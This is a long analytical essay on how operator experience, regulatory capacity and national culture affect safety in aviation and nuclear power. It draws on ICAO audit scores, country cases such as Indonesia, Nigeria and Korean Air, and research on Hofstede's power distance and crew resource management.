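DiBella (1993), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of the French Nuclear Power System*, describes how the French state utility, EDF, shared news of a fault among its plants. On a Saturday in June 1991, a worker at the Belleville plant noticed water on the floor. The water came from a faulty weld in a system that injects cooling water in an emergency. Belleville's safety staff immediately told the seven other sites with reactors of that type. By Tuesday, head office and the reactor's builder had settled on a temporary repair. Inspections then found the same fault at 13 of the 17 sister reactors.

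The case also shows the drawback of a standard fleet, since one bad weld design had spread to 14 reactors. France got three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power and could not easily close so many at once. DiBella also noticed that, because head office solved the shared problems, staff at the plants came to believe that Paris made all the important decisions, including those their own managers had made. A newcomer that buys a standard design and leaves every problem to the supplier could operate for years without its own staff learning to diagnose a fault.

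Lessons pass between companies and countries through incident reports, visits and people who change jobs. The IAEA and the World Association of Nuclear Operators run systems for sharing incidents. Wahlström writes in *Organisational learning in theory and practice* that these systems give each plant two duties, to report its own incidents and to apply the lessons of everyone else's. A new operator can read thousands of reports before it loads any fuel, but it will find the second duty harder, because only someone who knows the plant well can judge whether a valve failure in Finland could happen there.

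Experience with something similar may help less than a buyer expects. Boyd and colleagues found no sign that experience making smaller gas turbines improved the larger ones. Their study is about manufacturing, so it is only weak evidence about operation, but it should worry a country that plans to rely on its experience with a small research reactor. The seller may be learning too. Spain's first nuclear plant was also the first that American companies exported as a *turnkey* project, in which the supplier hands over a finished plant. De la Torre and Rubio-Varas, in *Learning by Doing*, treat it as an investment in knowledge for companies in both countries.

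### Forgetting

The standard learning curve gives every past year of operation the same weight, which assumes that operators never lose knowledge. But if an operator loses a fifth of its accumulated knowledge each year through resignations, retirement and disuse, and gains one reactor-year's worth by running its reactor, its knowledge levels off at five reactor-years. At that level it loses as much each year as it gains, so even fifty years of operation would leave it with no more than that.

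At these invented rates, the same operator would keep only a third of what it knew after stopping for five years, and about 5 per cent after thirteen years, the length of Onagawa's closure. Good records, simulators and visits to running plants would slow the loss, but the example shows how an old organisation can become a beginner again. Wahlström points out that a reactor with a sixty-year life needs several generations of staff, so an operator has to keep training new people even if the plant never closes for long.

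Experience can also make an operator less careful. Wahlström mentions the common view that long periods of good performance encourage complacency, and TEPCO had run Fukushima Daiichi for forty years when the tsunami came. The reactor that melted down at Three Mile Island had been in commercial service for three months and the one at Chernobyl for about two years, but both stood beside older reactors under the same management. Three accidents are too few to show any effect of age, but they fit the idea that daily operation teaches people about frequent problems. A control-room crew sees several reactor trips a year and learns from each, but it may never see a large tsunami or a melting core, so forty years of practice can leave it no better prepared for them.

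### How much of the extra risk should fade

The American evidence suggests that newcomers start with roughly twice the normal rate of minor incidents and that much of the excess disappears within a few years. The twelvefold excess among the new airlines, if real, would mean that inexperience matters far more for fatal accidents than for incidents, but three crashes are too few to establish that.

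Inexperience is a poor explanation for the gap in airline safety between countries. Barnett and Higgins found that the eightfold difference between flag carriers had barely changed in a quarter of a century. The group always included some young airlines, and the leaders were improving too, but most carriers gained a great deal of experience in that time without catching up. A government whose airlines have had a poor safety record for decades should look for causes that experience does not remove.

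Even a temporary increase in risk can account for a large share of the total danger when a single accident is catastrophic. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year under an experienced operator, but a new operator starts at ten times that risk and halves the excess every three years. Over a sixty-year life the chance of core damage is about 1 per cent, and nearly half of it falls in the first ten years. An operator can learn from a clumsy start-up or an unnecessary shutdown, but a meltdown is too harmful to accept as a way of gaining experience.

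A new operator can do some of its learning on simulators and at other operators' plants before the danger is present, and it can start one reactor and wait before starting the next. Regulators can also watch beginners more closely. In 1985 the NRC promised to monitor new plants closely for their first two years, especially those of first-time owners, and after the ValuJet crash an FAA review recommended extra surveillance of new airlines for at least five years. Both agencies had decades of experience with other operators, whereas Bangladesh's regulator is as new to power reactors as the company it oversees.

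## Whether regulatory capacity makes the difference

A weak regulator is the most obvious danger that an operator's experience does not remove. *Regulatory capacity* is a state's ability to license, inspect and compel operators, and it depends on legal powers, independence, money and expert staff. The best evidence of how much it matters comes from aviation, because ICAO has audited the regulators of 187 countries since 1999 and scores them on a common scale.

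### What an aviation regulator does

ICAO divides the work into eight *critical elements*. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, gives the average score for each, out of 100. The table compares the world with two of ICAO's regions:

| Critical element | What the state has to do | World | Europe and North Atlantic | West and Central Africa |
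|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Pass an aviation law that gives inspectors access and powers | 78 | 85 | 83 |
| Regulations | Turn international standards into detailed rules | 75 | 77 | 78 |
| State system | Set up an authority with enough money and staff | 73 | 78 | 71 |
| Qualified personnel | Set standards for technical staff and train them | 63 | 67 | 61 |
| Guidance and tools | Give staff manuals, procedures and equipment | 72 | 77 | 66 |
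| Licensing | Check pilots, airlines and airports before they start | 74 | 83 | 58 |
| Surveillance | Keep inspecting them afterwards | 63 | 77 | 48 |
| Resolution of safety issues | Make them fix what inspectors find | 57 | 70 | 36 |

For a regulator to stop an airline flying with worn tyres, the law has to let an inspector into the hangar, and a regulation has to specify how much wear is too much. Somebody has to hire the inspector, train them and give them a checklist. The regulator should have refused the airline a licence unless it had a proper maintenance system, and should visit often enough to notice if that system lapses. These steps only work if the regulator can then get the tyres changed, if necessary by grounding the aircraft.

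West and Central Africa's regulations score slightly higher than those of the European region, which has 56 states and extends well beyond the EU. But the African regulators score only half as well at resolving safety issues. Since 2014 their average for regulations has risen by 22 points, and their average for resolving safety issues by only 7. A government can easily adopt another country's aviation code more or less whole, but the copy can go out of date. ICAO found that 35 per cent of the states that had adopted or adapted foreign rules had no proper process for updating them when international standards changed.

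The auditors also score eight subject areas, such as aircraft operations and airports. Accident investigation is the weakest, at 56 per cent, and aircraft airworthiness is the strongest, at 82.5 per cent. Many states lack the laws, specialists and money to investigate a crash properly, so they miss lessons from their own accidents.

### How ICAO calculates the score

Auditors work through a list of *protocol questions*, of which there were 790 in the edition they used in these years. They leave out any that don't apply, such as questions about aircraft manufacturing in a country that makes no aircraft. The *effective implementation (EI) score* is the percentage of the rest that the state answers satisfactorily:

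$$\text{EI} = \frac{\text{satisfactory questions}}{\text{applicable questions}} \times 100$$

If 90 of the 790 questions don't apply to a country and it satisfies the auditors on 490 of the other 700, its EI score is 70 per cent. Across the 159 states with results for both dates, the world average rose from 62.47 per cent at the end of 2014 to 68.67 per cent at the end of 2024. According to ICAO's summary of the programme, 86 states score 75 per cent or above.

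Every question carries the same weight, so the country in the example could reach 80 per cent by writing 70 missing procedures, even if its inspectors never entered a hangar. ICAO can often verify written procedures without a visit. Because of this equal weighting, ICAO also calculates separate scores for the last three elements in the table and for the questions it considers most urgent. The questions cover only a sample of ICAO's standards, according to its description of the indicator.

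States' scores often change a lot between audits. In the ten years to 2024, ICAO audited 89 states more than once. Fifty of them improved, by an average of 21 points, but 39 got worse, by an average of 15. ICAO takes the overall rise of about 5 points as a sign that its audits improve oversight. The falls are more relevant to a buyer of dangerous technology. If they are real, a regulator can lose much of its capacity between audits. If they come from changes in the questions or the auditors, the score is a noisy measure, and researchers who use it will tend to underestimate how strongly good oversight correlates with safety.

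### Whether better scores go with fewer accidents

ICAO has long maintained that regulatory capacity makes a difference to safety. Its *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2011) reports that a 2010 conference was shown a correlation between accident rates and effective implementation (EI) scores, which measure a country's safety oversight, but it does not give the size of the correlation. ICAO's argument in its latest audit report is vaguer. The report compares the actual number of fatal accidents with the number the world would have had if the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999 had continued as traffic grew. ICAO attributes the large gap to the audits "together with other contributing factors", including better technology. The gap would be much the same if technology alone had caused it.

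Fatal accidents are so rare that any correlation between countries is hard to measure. Scheduled flights had 19 in 2010, so at least 170 of ICAO's 190 member states had none that year, whatever the quality of their regulators. Researchers therefore use models designed for counts that are mostly zero. A typical one assumes that the expected number of accidents, λ, depends on a country's traits *x* like this:

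$$\ln \lambda = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Each extra point on trait *x*₁ multiplies the expected number of accidents by exp(β₁). A coefficient of −0.2, for example, means 18 per cent fewer expected accidents per point.

The best independent support for ICAO's claim comes from work that began as a master's thesis at Purdue University. In *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, Spence (2013) found that fatality rates fell as states complied with more of ICAO's standards, regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its airline industry. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in a paper of the same title, again found a relationship using a similar model, and also found that fatality rates varied with a country's GDP and population. Wealth alone therefore probably does not explain why well-regulated countries have safer airlines, although counts of deaths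 depend heavily on a few disasters.

Accident analysts often blame regulators too. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety body, reported an IATA analysis that listed deficient oversight as a contributing factor in 33 per cent of accidents over five years. To judge that figure, we would need to know what share of safe flights took place under deficient oversight. If weak regulators oversee a tenth of the world's flights, the figure would mean that those flights are more than four times as dangerous as the rest. If they oversee a third, those flights would be no more dangerous than the rest.

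### Courts, corruption and political stability

Other researchers have studied the wider state rather than the aviation regulator alone. The World Bank's *governance indicators* score countries on government effectiveness, regulatory quality, corruption, stability and similar traits, based largely on surveys and expert judgements. *Governance and effectiveness in aviation safety oversight* (2026) relates the first two to EI scores. It uses a *structural equation model*, which combines several imperfect measures to infer a trait that can't be measured directly, such as government effectiveness, and estimates how strongly that trait is associated with an outcome. Countries with more effective governments had higher EI scores, and this link was clearer than the one between regulatory quality and EI scores.

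The study suggests that a weak civil service will probably produce a weak aviation regulator. This is unsurprising, because an aviation authority recruits from the same universities as the rest of the government and often draws on the same budget. However, the study uses audit scores as its outcome and does not test whether weak regulation leads to passenger deaths.

Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, in *Flying safe* (2025), did use accidents as the outcome. They studied 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016 and counted each airline's accidents per year, leaving out those due to crime or wildlife. The main subject was company boards, but they also tested country scores on scales of up to ten. Converted from their coefficients, a country one point better had this many fewer accidents per airline:

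| Trait of the country | Courts, law and corruption tested together | All country scores tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the courts | 17% | 33% |
| Rule of law | 14% | 11% |
| Freedom from corruption | 9%, possibly chance | 7%, possibly chance |
| Quality of airports | 8%, tested separately | 27% |

The size of the effect depends heavily on which other scores are in the model. For a country whose courts score five points lower, the first column implies about 2.6 times as many accidents and the second about seven times as many. The weak result for corruption is the closest this research comes to not finding the expected link. It doesn't show that corruption is harmless, because efficient courts and low corruption tend to occur together (the correlation is 0.80), which makes their effects hard to separate.

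There is a more technical problem. Khadivar and colleagues write that they included *fixed effects*, which give each airline its own baseline and so compare it only with itself in other years. That would be a strong design, since it removes everything permanent about a country. But their scores for courts, law and corruption come from a 1998 source and never change during the study, so comparing an airline with itself could reveal nothing about them. The published fit statistics suggest that the baselines were missing. One of these, the Akaike information criterion, is

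$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

where *k* is the number of quantities the model estimates and *L* is the likelihood. For the first column of the table, AIC is 2,495.66 and −2 ln *L* is 2,483.66, so *k* is 6. The model has five listed variables and a constant, which leaves no room for hundreds of airline baselines. The results therefore seem to compare countries with each other, and anything else that differs between those countries could be responsible.

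The researchers also lacked flight counts for each airline, so they adjusted for the number of take-offs in its country. Before any adjustment, years in which an airline had an accident came from countries with slightly *better* scores for the rule of law (7.5 against 7.2) and for airports (7.6 against 7.3). Large airlines in rich countries have more accidents in total because they fly more. If the adjustment did not fully account for this, the true benefit of good institutions may be larger than the table shows.

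Faure and Cáceres Malachowski (2025), in *Political Turbulence and Aviation Safety*, combined an accident database with measures of political instability from the World Bank and V-Dem, a research project on democracy, for each country and year from 1996 to 2022. After controlling for other variables, they found that more unstable countries had more accidents. They suggest that instability leads governments to give aviation safety a lower priority. This is plausible, but instability can also cause crashes without involving the regulator. Fighting damages airports and radar, and armed groups sometimes shoot at aircraft. They also conclude that safety work is effective only alongside political stabilisation, which goes well beyond what a correlation can support.

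### What else could explain the link

Income is the obvious alternative explanation. A rich country can afford inspectors, but it can also afford approach lights, weather radar, long runways and young aircraft, and any of these might be the reason it has fewer crashes. Spence's result counts against the simplest version of this objection, but two equally rich countries could still differ in both their regulators and their airports, perhaps because one government takes aviation more seriously. The strong result for airports in Khadivar and colleagues' fuller model suggests that regulators are only part of the explanation. So does Barnett and Wang's finding that rich and poor countries' airlines had the same death risk on the routes they shared.

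Countries with more air traffic also generally have better regulators. ICAO showed in 2011 that EI scores tend to rise with the number of departures. More flights bring in more fees to pay inspectors, but they also give airlines more experience and justify better airports.

Poor reporting distorts the figures in the other direction. The countries that score worst on accident investigation probably record the fewest minor accidents, which makes them look safer than they are. Crashes of large jets are widely reported, so data on fatal accidents are more reliable, although the missing flight counts that Oster and colleagues warn about also affect fatal accident rates.

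Accidents can also change the regulator. After two disasters, a government may pass a new law and hire inspectors, and its EI score will then rise soon after its worst years. A study that compares accidents with the latest audit scores could therefore find almost no link, even if the reform worked.

### Foreign bans

The best way to avoid these problems is to follow a country whose regulator changes quickly while its mountains and income stay about the same. Foreign restrictions on airlines provide some cases. Since 1992 the FAA has assessed the regulators of countries whose airlines fly to the United States. It puts those that meet ICAO's standards in Category 1 and the others in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing US flights but can't add new ones. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, whose members share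 a regulator, was downgraded to Category 2. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006, and it can ban a single airline or every airline that a regulator licenses.

A downgrade is a weak predictor of accidents over the next few years. Israel was in Category 2 from 2008 to 2012 and India from January 2014 to April 2015, when it regained its rating after hiring more inspectors. Neither country's airlines had a fatal crash while downgraded. But Indian airlines made only about a million flights in that period, so by the rule of three their true rate could have been as high as three fatal crashes per million, several times the world average. A regulator can fall short of the standard for years before the accident figures reflect it, if they ever do.

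The opposite error is to credit a ban with any improvement that follows it. Suppose many countries each average one fatal crash every two years. By chance, about one in eleven will have two or more in a given year, and foreign regulators will look hardest at those. The next year, those countries will average half a crash each, a fall of more than three-quarters, even if nobody has changed anything.

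### Indonesia after 2007

Indonesia had four crashes that each killed more than 20 people between November 2004 and March 2007. The FAA lowered the country's safety oversight rating to Category 2 in April 2007, and the EU banned all its airlines that July. The government withdrew the licence of Adam Air, which had lost a Boeing 737 with 102 people aboard, and passed a new aviation law in 2009. The EU readmitted the national carrier, Garuda, in 2009 and the last of the other airlines in 2018. The FAA restored the Category 1 rating in 2016.

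In the fourteen years after the downgrade, Indonesian airlines had five crashes on that scale, while their traffic more than doubled before the pandemic. Even if the normal rate before 2007 had been only one crash every two years, the same risk per flight would have produced more than ten, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. *Linking Implementation of Public Policy and Pilot Airmanship to Flight Safety*, a survey of 270 Indonesian commercial pilots, also starts from the observation that the accident rate has declined, though several accidents still happen every year.

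The regulator is harder to credit, because much of the fall in accidents came before it could satisfy the auditors. Indonesia's EI score was still about 45 per cent in 2014, seven years after the ban, and rose to about 80 per cent by 2017. New aircraft may explain part of the fall in accidents. The closure of the worst airlines may also explain part of it, though that was itself an act of enforcement.

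The ban also put little pressure on airlines that didn't need to fly to Europe. Lion Air, which mainly flew within Indonesia, was still on the EU's list in March 2013 when it ordered 234 aircraft from Airbus at a ceremony in the French president's palace.

A new Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX then crashed in October 2018, four months after the EU had lifted its last restrictions, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesia's investigators found failings in maintenance and crew training. They also found that the flight-control system, which the FAA had certified, could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. An importing country usually accepts the judgement of the regulator in the country where the aircraft was made, so its own EI score gives no protection if that judgement is wrong.

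### Nigeria after 2005

Three crashes by Nigerian airlines, in October 2005, December 2005 and October 2006, killed more than 300 people. A new civil aviation act in 2006 made the regulator autonomous and gave it a share of a 5 per cent charge on tickets, so it no longer depended on the annual budget. The regulator made airlines show that they had enough capital and removed older aircraft from service. The FAA gave Nigeria a Category 1 safety rating in August 2010.

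The country's scheduled airlines went more than five and a half years without another fatal crash. If they had previously averaged one every three years, a gap that long would happen by chance about 15 per cent of the time, so the record is encouraging but not conclusive. The gap ended in June 2012, when a Dana Air jet lost power in both engines and crashed into a suburb of Lagos, killing all 153 people aboard and several on the ground.

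Nigeria's reform is the clearer of the two tests of whether the regulator makes a difference, because the good years came after the government changed the regulator. But the government also changed the fleet and the companies at the same time.

### A good regulator in a weak state

Nigeria did this while its electricity grid was constantly failing, which suggests that one agency can be much better than the state around it. Political scientists call such agencies *pockets of effectiveness*. South Africa is a recent example with a better audit score. According to Deneys, a South African law firm, the country's EI score was 91.23 per cent in 2023 and a preliminary 95.12 per cent in April 2026, the highest in Africa and eighth in the world. In 2023 the state electricity company cut off customers on most days. South Africa has independent courts and a long-established airline industry, so it is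 not a weak state in every respect, but its government didn't manage all its infrastructure equally well.

Aviation has several features that make it easier to build a capable regulator. The regulator needs a few hundred specialists at most, so a government can pay them properly without raising wages across the civil service. ICAO recommends that states offer pay and conditions good enough to recruit and keep them, and ticket charges supply the money. The standards are already written, and foreign auditors check compliance. Airlines that want to fly abroad also have a reason to want a competent regulator at home, because its failure can shut them out of the United States or Europe. This partly reverses the usual incentive for an industry to weaken its regulator, though not for airlines that fly only domestic routes. A nuclear regulator has fewer of these advantages, since it often oversees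 a single state-owned company whose reactors don't need foreign governments' permission to operate.

Enforcement is the hardest part of regulation to insulate from the rest of the state. A well-paid inspector can find a fault alone, but grounding an airline with powerful owners requires courts that will uphold the decision and ministers who won't reverse it. This may be why efficient courts stand out in Khadivar and colleagues' results, and why African regulators score so much worse on resolving safety issues than on writing rules. Nigeria's president dismissed the head of the reformed regulator in March 2013, nine months after the Dana Air crash. Even the ticket charge has a drawback, because a regulator that depends on it loses income whenever it grounds an airline.

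## Whether national culture explains safety

An inspector can check that an airline has trained its first officers, but not whether one of them will contradict a captain. Some writers think this depends heavily on the country. They argue that people in some countries defer more to authority, so junior staff from those countries are slower to challenge a senior colleague's mistake, and mistakes that somebody could have corrected become accidents. If they are right, a country with a strong respect for rank will run dangerous technology less safely even if it has good equipment and a good regulator.

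Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *Outliers* (2008) made the argument famous, with Korean Air as its main example. In July 2013, a Boeing 777 of another South Korean airline, Asiana, struck a sea wall at San Francisco, killing three of the 307 people aboard. Some observers asked whether Korean culture was involved (National Geographic, 2013). The New Republic's *Asiana Crash* mocked the idea by asking in its headline why Europeans cause so many train crashes, which illustrates a bias in the evidence. Commentators seldom blame culture for a crash in their own country, so the accidents they attribute to culture will be mostly foreign, whatever the actual causes.

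### How Hofstede measured culture

Researchers usually measure deference with scores devised by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. He based them on a survey of 116,000 IBM employees in 40 countries between 1968 and 1972 (Yamaç 2025, *The impact of societal culture and organizational culture on nuclear safety culture*). Because the employees all worked for one company, Hofstede attributed the differences in their answers to their countries. Later surveys extended the scores to almost 80 countries.

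*Power distance* is the extent to which people in a country accept unequal authority. Hofstede calculated it from three answers:

$$\text{PDI} = 135 - 25a + b - c$$

Here *a* is the average answer to a question about how often employees are afraid to disagree with their managers, from 1 (very frequently) to 5 (very seldom). *b* is the percentage who see their own manager as autocratic or paternalistic, and *c* is the percentage who would prefer a manager who consults them. If the average answer is 3 and the two percentages are equal, the score is 60, the same as South Korea's. Austria scores 11, the United States 40 and Malaysia 104.

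*Individualism* is the extent to which people put their own goals and judgement before those of their group. Hofstede derived each country's score from what employees wanted in a job. Wanting free time and independence raised the score, and wanting training lowered it. This makes it harder to argue that individualism makes flying safer, because safe flying depends on training.

Pilots seem to differ between countries in much the same way as the IBM employees Hofstede surveyed. Robert Helmreich and Ashleigh Merritt, psychologists at the University of Texas, surveyed airline pilots around the world in the 1990s. Merritt later analysed answers from 9,400 male pilots in 19 countries, and their national averages for power distance had a correlation of 0.87 with Hofstede's. This is good evidence that pilots keep their country's attitudes when they join the profession. But a national average is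 a poor guide to how a particular crew will behave, and a pilot who says in a survey that juniors should defer may still shout a warning when the plane is about to hit the ground.

### Barnett's conjecture

In 2010, Barnett used Hofstede's national culture scores to try to explain why the airlines of the advancing nations were so much more dangerous than those of the First World. The advancing nations scored almost the same as the least developed countries on power distance and individualism, and their safety records were also closer to those countries' than to the First World's. He told the Taipei Times that a colleague who saw the captain "doing something screwy" would ask about it in some places but not in others. He also thought that people in individualist countries would be more willing to go beyond their instructions in an emergency.

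Barnett became more cautious after the next set of data. The advancing nations, South Korea among them, had become safer too quickly for a change in national character to be the reason. In 2013 he warned readers to consider this before offering cultural "explanations" of why these countries could not match the safest ones.

Part of that improvement did not last, so the countries that Barnett later moved into his safest group are a better reason to doubt the conjecture. One of them, China, scores 80 for power distance and 20 for individualism, compared with 40 and 91 for the United States. Another, Romania, scores 90 for power distance. Deference may still cause some accidents in these countries, but it did not stop them from becoming very safe.

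### Power distance and accident counts

Several studies have found that countries with high power distance have more accidents. *Culture and Plane Crashes* (Enomoto and Geisler, 2017) describes two of them, a 1993 Boeing study of airlines and a comparison of 14 NATO air forces by Joseph Soeters and Peter Boer. The second is more interesting because the air forces belong to one alliance and the result held after Soeters and Boer allowed for mechanical failures. But 14 countries is a very small sample, and the richer members can probably afford newer aircraft and more flying practice.

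Enomoto and Geisler tested whether the link held after accounting for wealth and weather. They counted accidents in 68 countries from 1970 to 2012 and estimated how the number varied with flights, income per head, rain and snow in freezing months, and one of Hofstede's scores. Each extra point of power distance was associated with about half an accident more over the 43 years, and each extra point of individualism with about half an accident less. Both results were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

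These figures are hard to believe because the model adds the same number of accidents for each point of power distance, whether a country has 400,000 flights or 300 million. Malaysia, which has the highest score, had 5 accidents, while the published coefficients predict about 70.

The controls are also weak. Enomoto and Geisler had too little data on airports and training, so they used income per head as a proxy for both. Where they could check, income correlated only weakly with airport investment (0.14), spending on airport maintenance (0.05) and years of schooling (0.19). The model has no measure of how well a country trains its pilots or oversees its airlines, such as its EI score, so the apparent effect of power distance may be due to poor training or inspection.

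The accident counts are also a poor test of the theory. They include cargo, military and corporate aircraft, and the study describes them as accidents "in a country". If that means where the aircraft crashed, South Korea's count leaves out Korean Air's best-known disasters, which happened in Guam and England.

Enomoto and Geisler published all their data, which allows a simpler comparison. The table divides the 68 countries by income and power distance and gives the median number of accidents per million flights in each group:

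| Income per head | Power distance of 50 or less | Power distance above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $20,000 | 3.9 (16 countries) | 3.1 (14 countries) |
| $20,000 or less | 10.6 (4 countries) | 17.6 (34 countries) |

Among the richer countries, those with high power distance had slightly fewer accidents. Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan and Kuwait all had lower rates than the United States. Among the poorer countries, those with high power distance did worse, but they can be compared with only four others, Costa Rica, Hungary, Jamaica and South Africa. Nearly every poor country in the data has high power distance, so any harm from poverty will look like harm from deference unless the model measures poverty's effects very well.

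Hofstede's survey gave eleven Arab countries a single shared power distance score of 80, but their accident rates ranged from about 3 per million flights in Qatar, Kuwait and Tunisia to 135 in Sudan. The score therefore cannot explain the difference.

### What crews said before accidents

Accident counts show only whether deference and crashes occur in the same countries. In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) looked for how one might lead to the other. They collected transcripts of 172 accidents, mostly from cockpit voice recorders, with 14,128 remarks by identified flight crew members. Their assistants marked each remark that raised a danger and whether the others acted on it, agreed, disagreed or ignored it.

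A crew member raised a danger in all but two of the accidents, and one of those two was the 1985 bombing of an Air India jet. The count includes warnings from captains, so it does not show that junior crew members spoke up as often as they should have.

The results for juniors give the cultural argument its best support. In countries that scored 50 points higher on power distance, the odds that a junior's remark raised a danger were about a third lower, while captains raised dangers more often. The transcript of Asiana's San Francisco crash also had one of the lowest rates of warning, at 1.1 per cent of remarks against an average of 14 per cent. But 50 points is a big difference. South Korea scores only 20 points higher than the United States, and by the same estimate the odds there would be only about 15 per cent lower.

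Power distance made almost no difference to whether captains listened. In an American-registered cargo jet that stalled on approach, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew were looking for a light near the runway. The aircraft crashed even though the engineer had given the kind of warning that, according to the theory, a deferential junior would withhold.

Noort and colleagues studied only flights that crashed, so their data exclude flights saved by a first officer's warning. Such rescues may be more common where juniors speak freely, in which case the study would underestimate the value of speaking up. They also had to infer each pilot's culture from the airline's country, and many airlines employ foreign pilots.

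### Crew resource management

Airlines began teaching crews to challenge captains because of accidents in the United States, which has fairly low power distance. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The first officer and flight engineer mentioned the fuel several times but never insisted. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. United started a course for its crews in 1981, drawing on NASA research, and other airlines followed.

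The training became known as *crew resource management* (CRM). It teaches captains to brief the whole crew and ask for objections before a problem arises. Junior crew members learn to state a concern directly, propose an action and repeat themselves more forcefully if nobody responds. Crews then practise emergencies together in a simulator and discuss how they communicated.

*Intercultural and Plane Crashes* describes CRM as "a rare cultural combination" of low power distance, because everyone speaks freely, and collectivism, because the crew depend on each other. The combination is also rare in Hofstede's scores, where only three of Enomoto and Geisler's 68 countries (Costa Rica, Jamaica and Trinidad) score below 50 on both power distance and individualism. Pilots almost everywhere therefore have to learn something that their national culture does not encourage. Americans, for example, may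 find it easy to speak up but harder to work as a team. This also casts doubt on Barnett's point about individualism, since CRM, the standard remedy for poor communication, requires pilots to be less individualistic.

Many foreign airlines bought ready-made American training courses for pilots in the early 1990s. Helmreich, Merritt and their colleague John Wilhelm wrote in 1999 that the courses had disappointing results even in Britain, which is culturally close to the United States. They thought that telling junior crew to be assertive would have little effect where most people found assertiveness rude. Malaysia Airlines designed a course that instead treated its pilots' respect for rank and loyalty to the group as strengths. Such a course can present a warning as a way of protecting the captain from a mistake, so that a first officer can speak up without being rude.

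The cockpit transcripts partly fit this account. Noort and colleagues found that crews became better at listening to warnings over the years, but only at airlines from countries with low power distance. They dated the start of CRM to 1981 for every airline, but many airlines outside the United States adopted it much later, so some of the training's apparent failure may be due to late adoption.

### Korean Air

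Korean Air had five fatal accidents between 1980 and 1999, not counting a bombing and an attack by a Soviet fighter. In the worst, in August 1997, a Boeing 747 flew into a hill while approaching Guam at night, and 228 people died. The captain was tired and had misjudged the approach. The first officer did not call for him to abandon the landing until seconds before impact. American investigators blamed the captain for how he flew the approach and the other two crew members in the cockpit for failing to challenge him. They also found that the FAA had restricted a ground-based warning system that could have alerted the controller.

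Deference is an even more natural explanation for the last of the five. In December 1999 a cargo 747 with a faulty instrument on the captain's side took off from Stansted, near London, and rolled steeply to the left. The flight engineer called out the bank several times, but the first officer, whose instrument was working, said nothing and did not take the controls. All four people aboard died.

An earlier accident, in 1994, does not fit the pattern. A first officer tried to abort a landing at Jeju against the captain's wishes, and the two fought over the controls. The aircraft ran off the runway and burned, although everyone escaped. Crews need an agreed way to resolve disagreements, so that first officers neither stay silent nor fight the captain for the controls.

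After the 1999 crashes, the airline made many changes at once. Its founder gave up the chairmanship. David Greenberg, a former Delta Air Lines executive, took over flight operations in 2000, and a Boeing subsidiary took over much of the training. The airline based promotions more on ability and less on seniority and air force connections. It also demanded better English. Gladwell stressed this because Korean grammar marks the relative rank of the speaker and the listener, whereas English mostly does not. Better English also helps pilots understand foreign controllers, so the change could have improved safety without altering how crew members treated each other.

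Korean Air then went 25 years, to the end of 2024, without another fatal accident. If the old rate of one every four years had continued, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 500. Even if the underlying rate had been only half that, with bad luck doubling the earlier count, the chance would have been about 1 in 23. Accounting for the growth in the airline's traffic would make both chances smaller.

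Korean culture cannot have changed enough in a few years to explain Korean Air's improvement. The reforms may have worked partly because they addressed deference, which would mean that culture had contributed to the earlier crashes and that the airline learned to limit its effects. Oversight also changed. The FAA put South Korea in Category 2 for four months in 2001, and the government strengthened its regulator. One airline's history is not enough to separate these causes, but it is very strong evidence that a country with a hierarchical culture can have a safe airline.

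South Korea's other airlines share the same national culture, and some have done worse. Asiana lost a cargo jet and its two pilots in 2011, two years before its San Francisco crash. Two accidents are too few to rank the airlines, but each airline's management is a more promising place to look for a cause than their shared nationality.

### Different ways to run a nuclear plant

Reactor accidents are too rare to compare with Hofstede's scores for national culture, so researchers have looked at how people run the plants. Gene Rochlin of the Berkeley group and Alexandra von Meier compared plants across several countries in *Nuclear Power Operations* (1994). They found that plants with good records were organised differently from one another, which suggests there is more than one way to be reliable.

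Plants within a country can differ just as much. *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants* (Bourrier, 1996) compares how staff organised repairs while a reactor was shut down. Maintenance crews want to finish quickly, and control-room operators want as little disturbance as possible. At one plant, a planning centre of almost a hundred people settled these conflicts. The other had only 37 planners and let the two groups argue until they agreed, which both found difficult but valued. Bourrier had earlier studied a French plant where managers left gaps in the written procedures and workers filled them without official recognition. The plant lacked some traits of a high-reliability organisation but had an impressive safety record.

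Staffing regulation does not closely follow national culture either. In *An International Comparison of Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Staffing Regulations and Practice*, Melber, Hauth and colleagues (1994) found that Germany and the United States relied most on general staffing rules for every plant, while France and Britain put the requirements in each plant's licence. Yet France scores 68 for power distance, while Britain and Germany both score 35. The study did not compare the plants' safety, so it does not show which approach works better.

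France also shows how an organisation can get people to report mistakes while remaining hierarchical. DiBella found a steep hierarchy at EDF, with 35 pay levels and widespread deference to head office. But the company tried to treat errors as chances to learn, and its policy of not firing staff made admitting them less dangerous. DiBella assumed from the start that there is no single correct way to manage nuclear power, so his study does not test that idea, but it describes a mechanism that a new operator in another hierarchical country could use.

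Yamaç, who works for Turkey's state nuclear company, is more concerned about national culture. His article compares Hofstede's dimensions with ten traits that the nuclear industry's safety bodies want to see, such as a questioning attitude and freedom to raise concerns. He concludes that five cultural characteristics hinder a good nuclear safety culture: high power distance, collectivism, a focus on the short term, *uncertainty avoidance* (a preference for clear rules over ambiguity) and "femininity" (Hofstede's term for valuing harmony and quality of life above competition).

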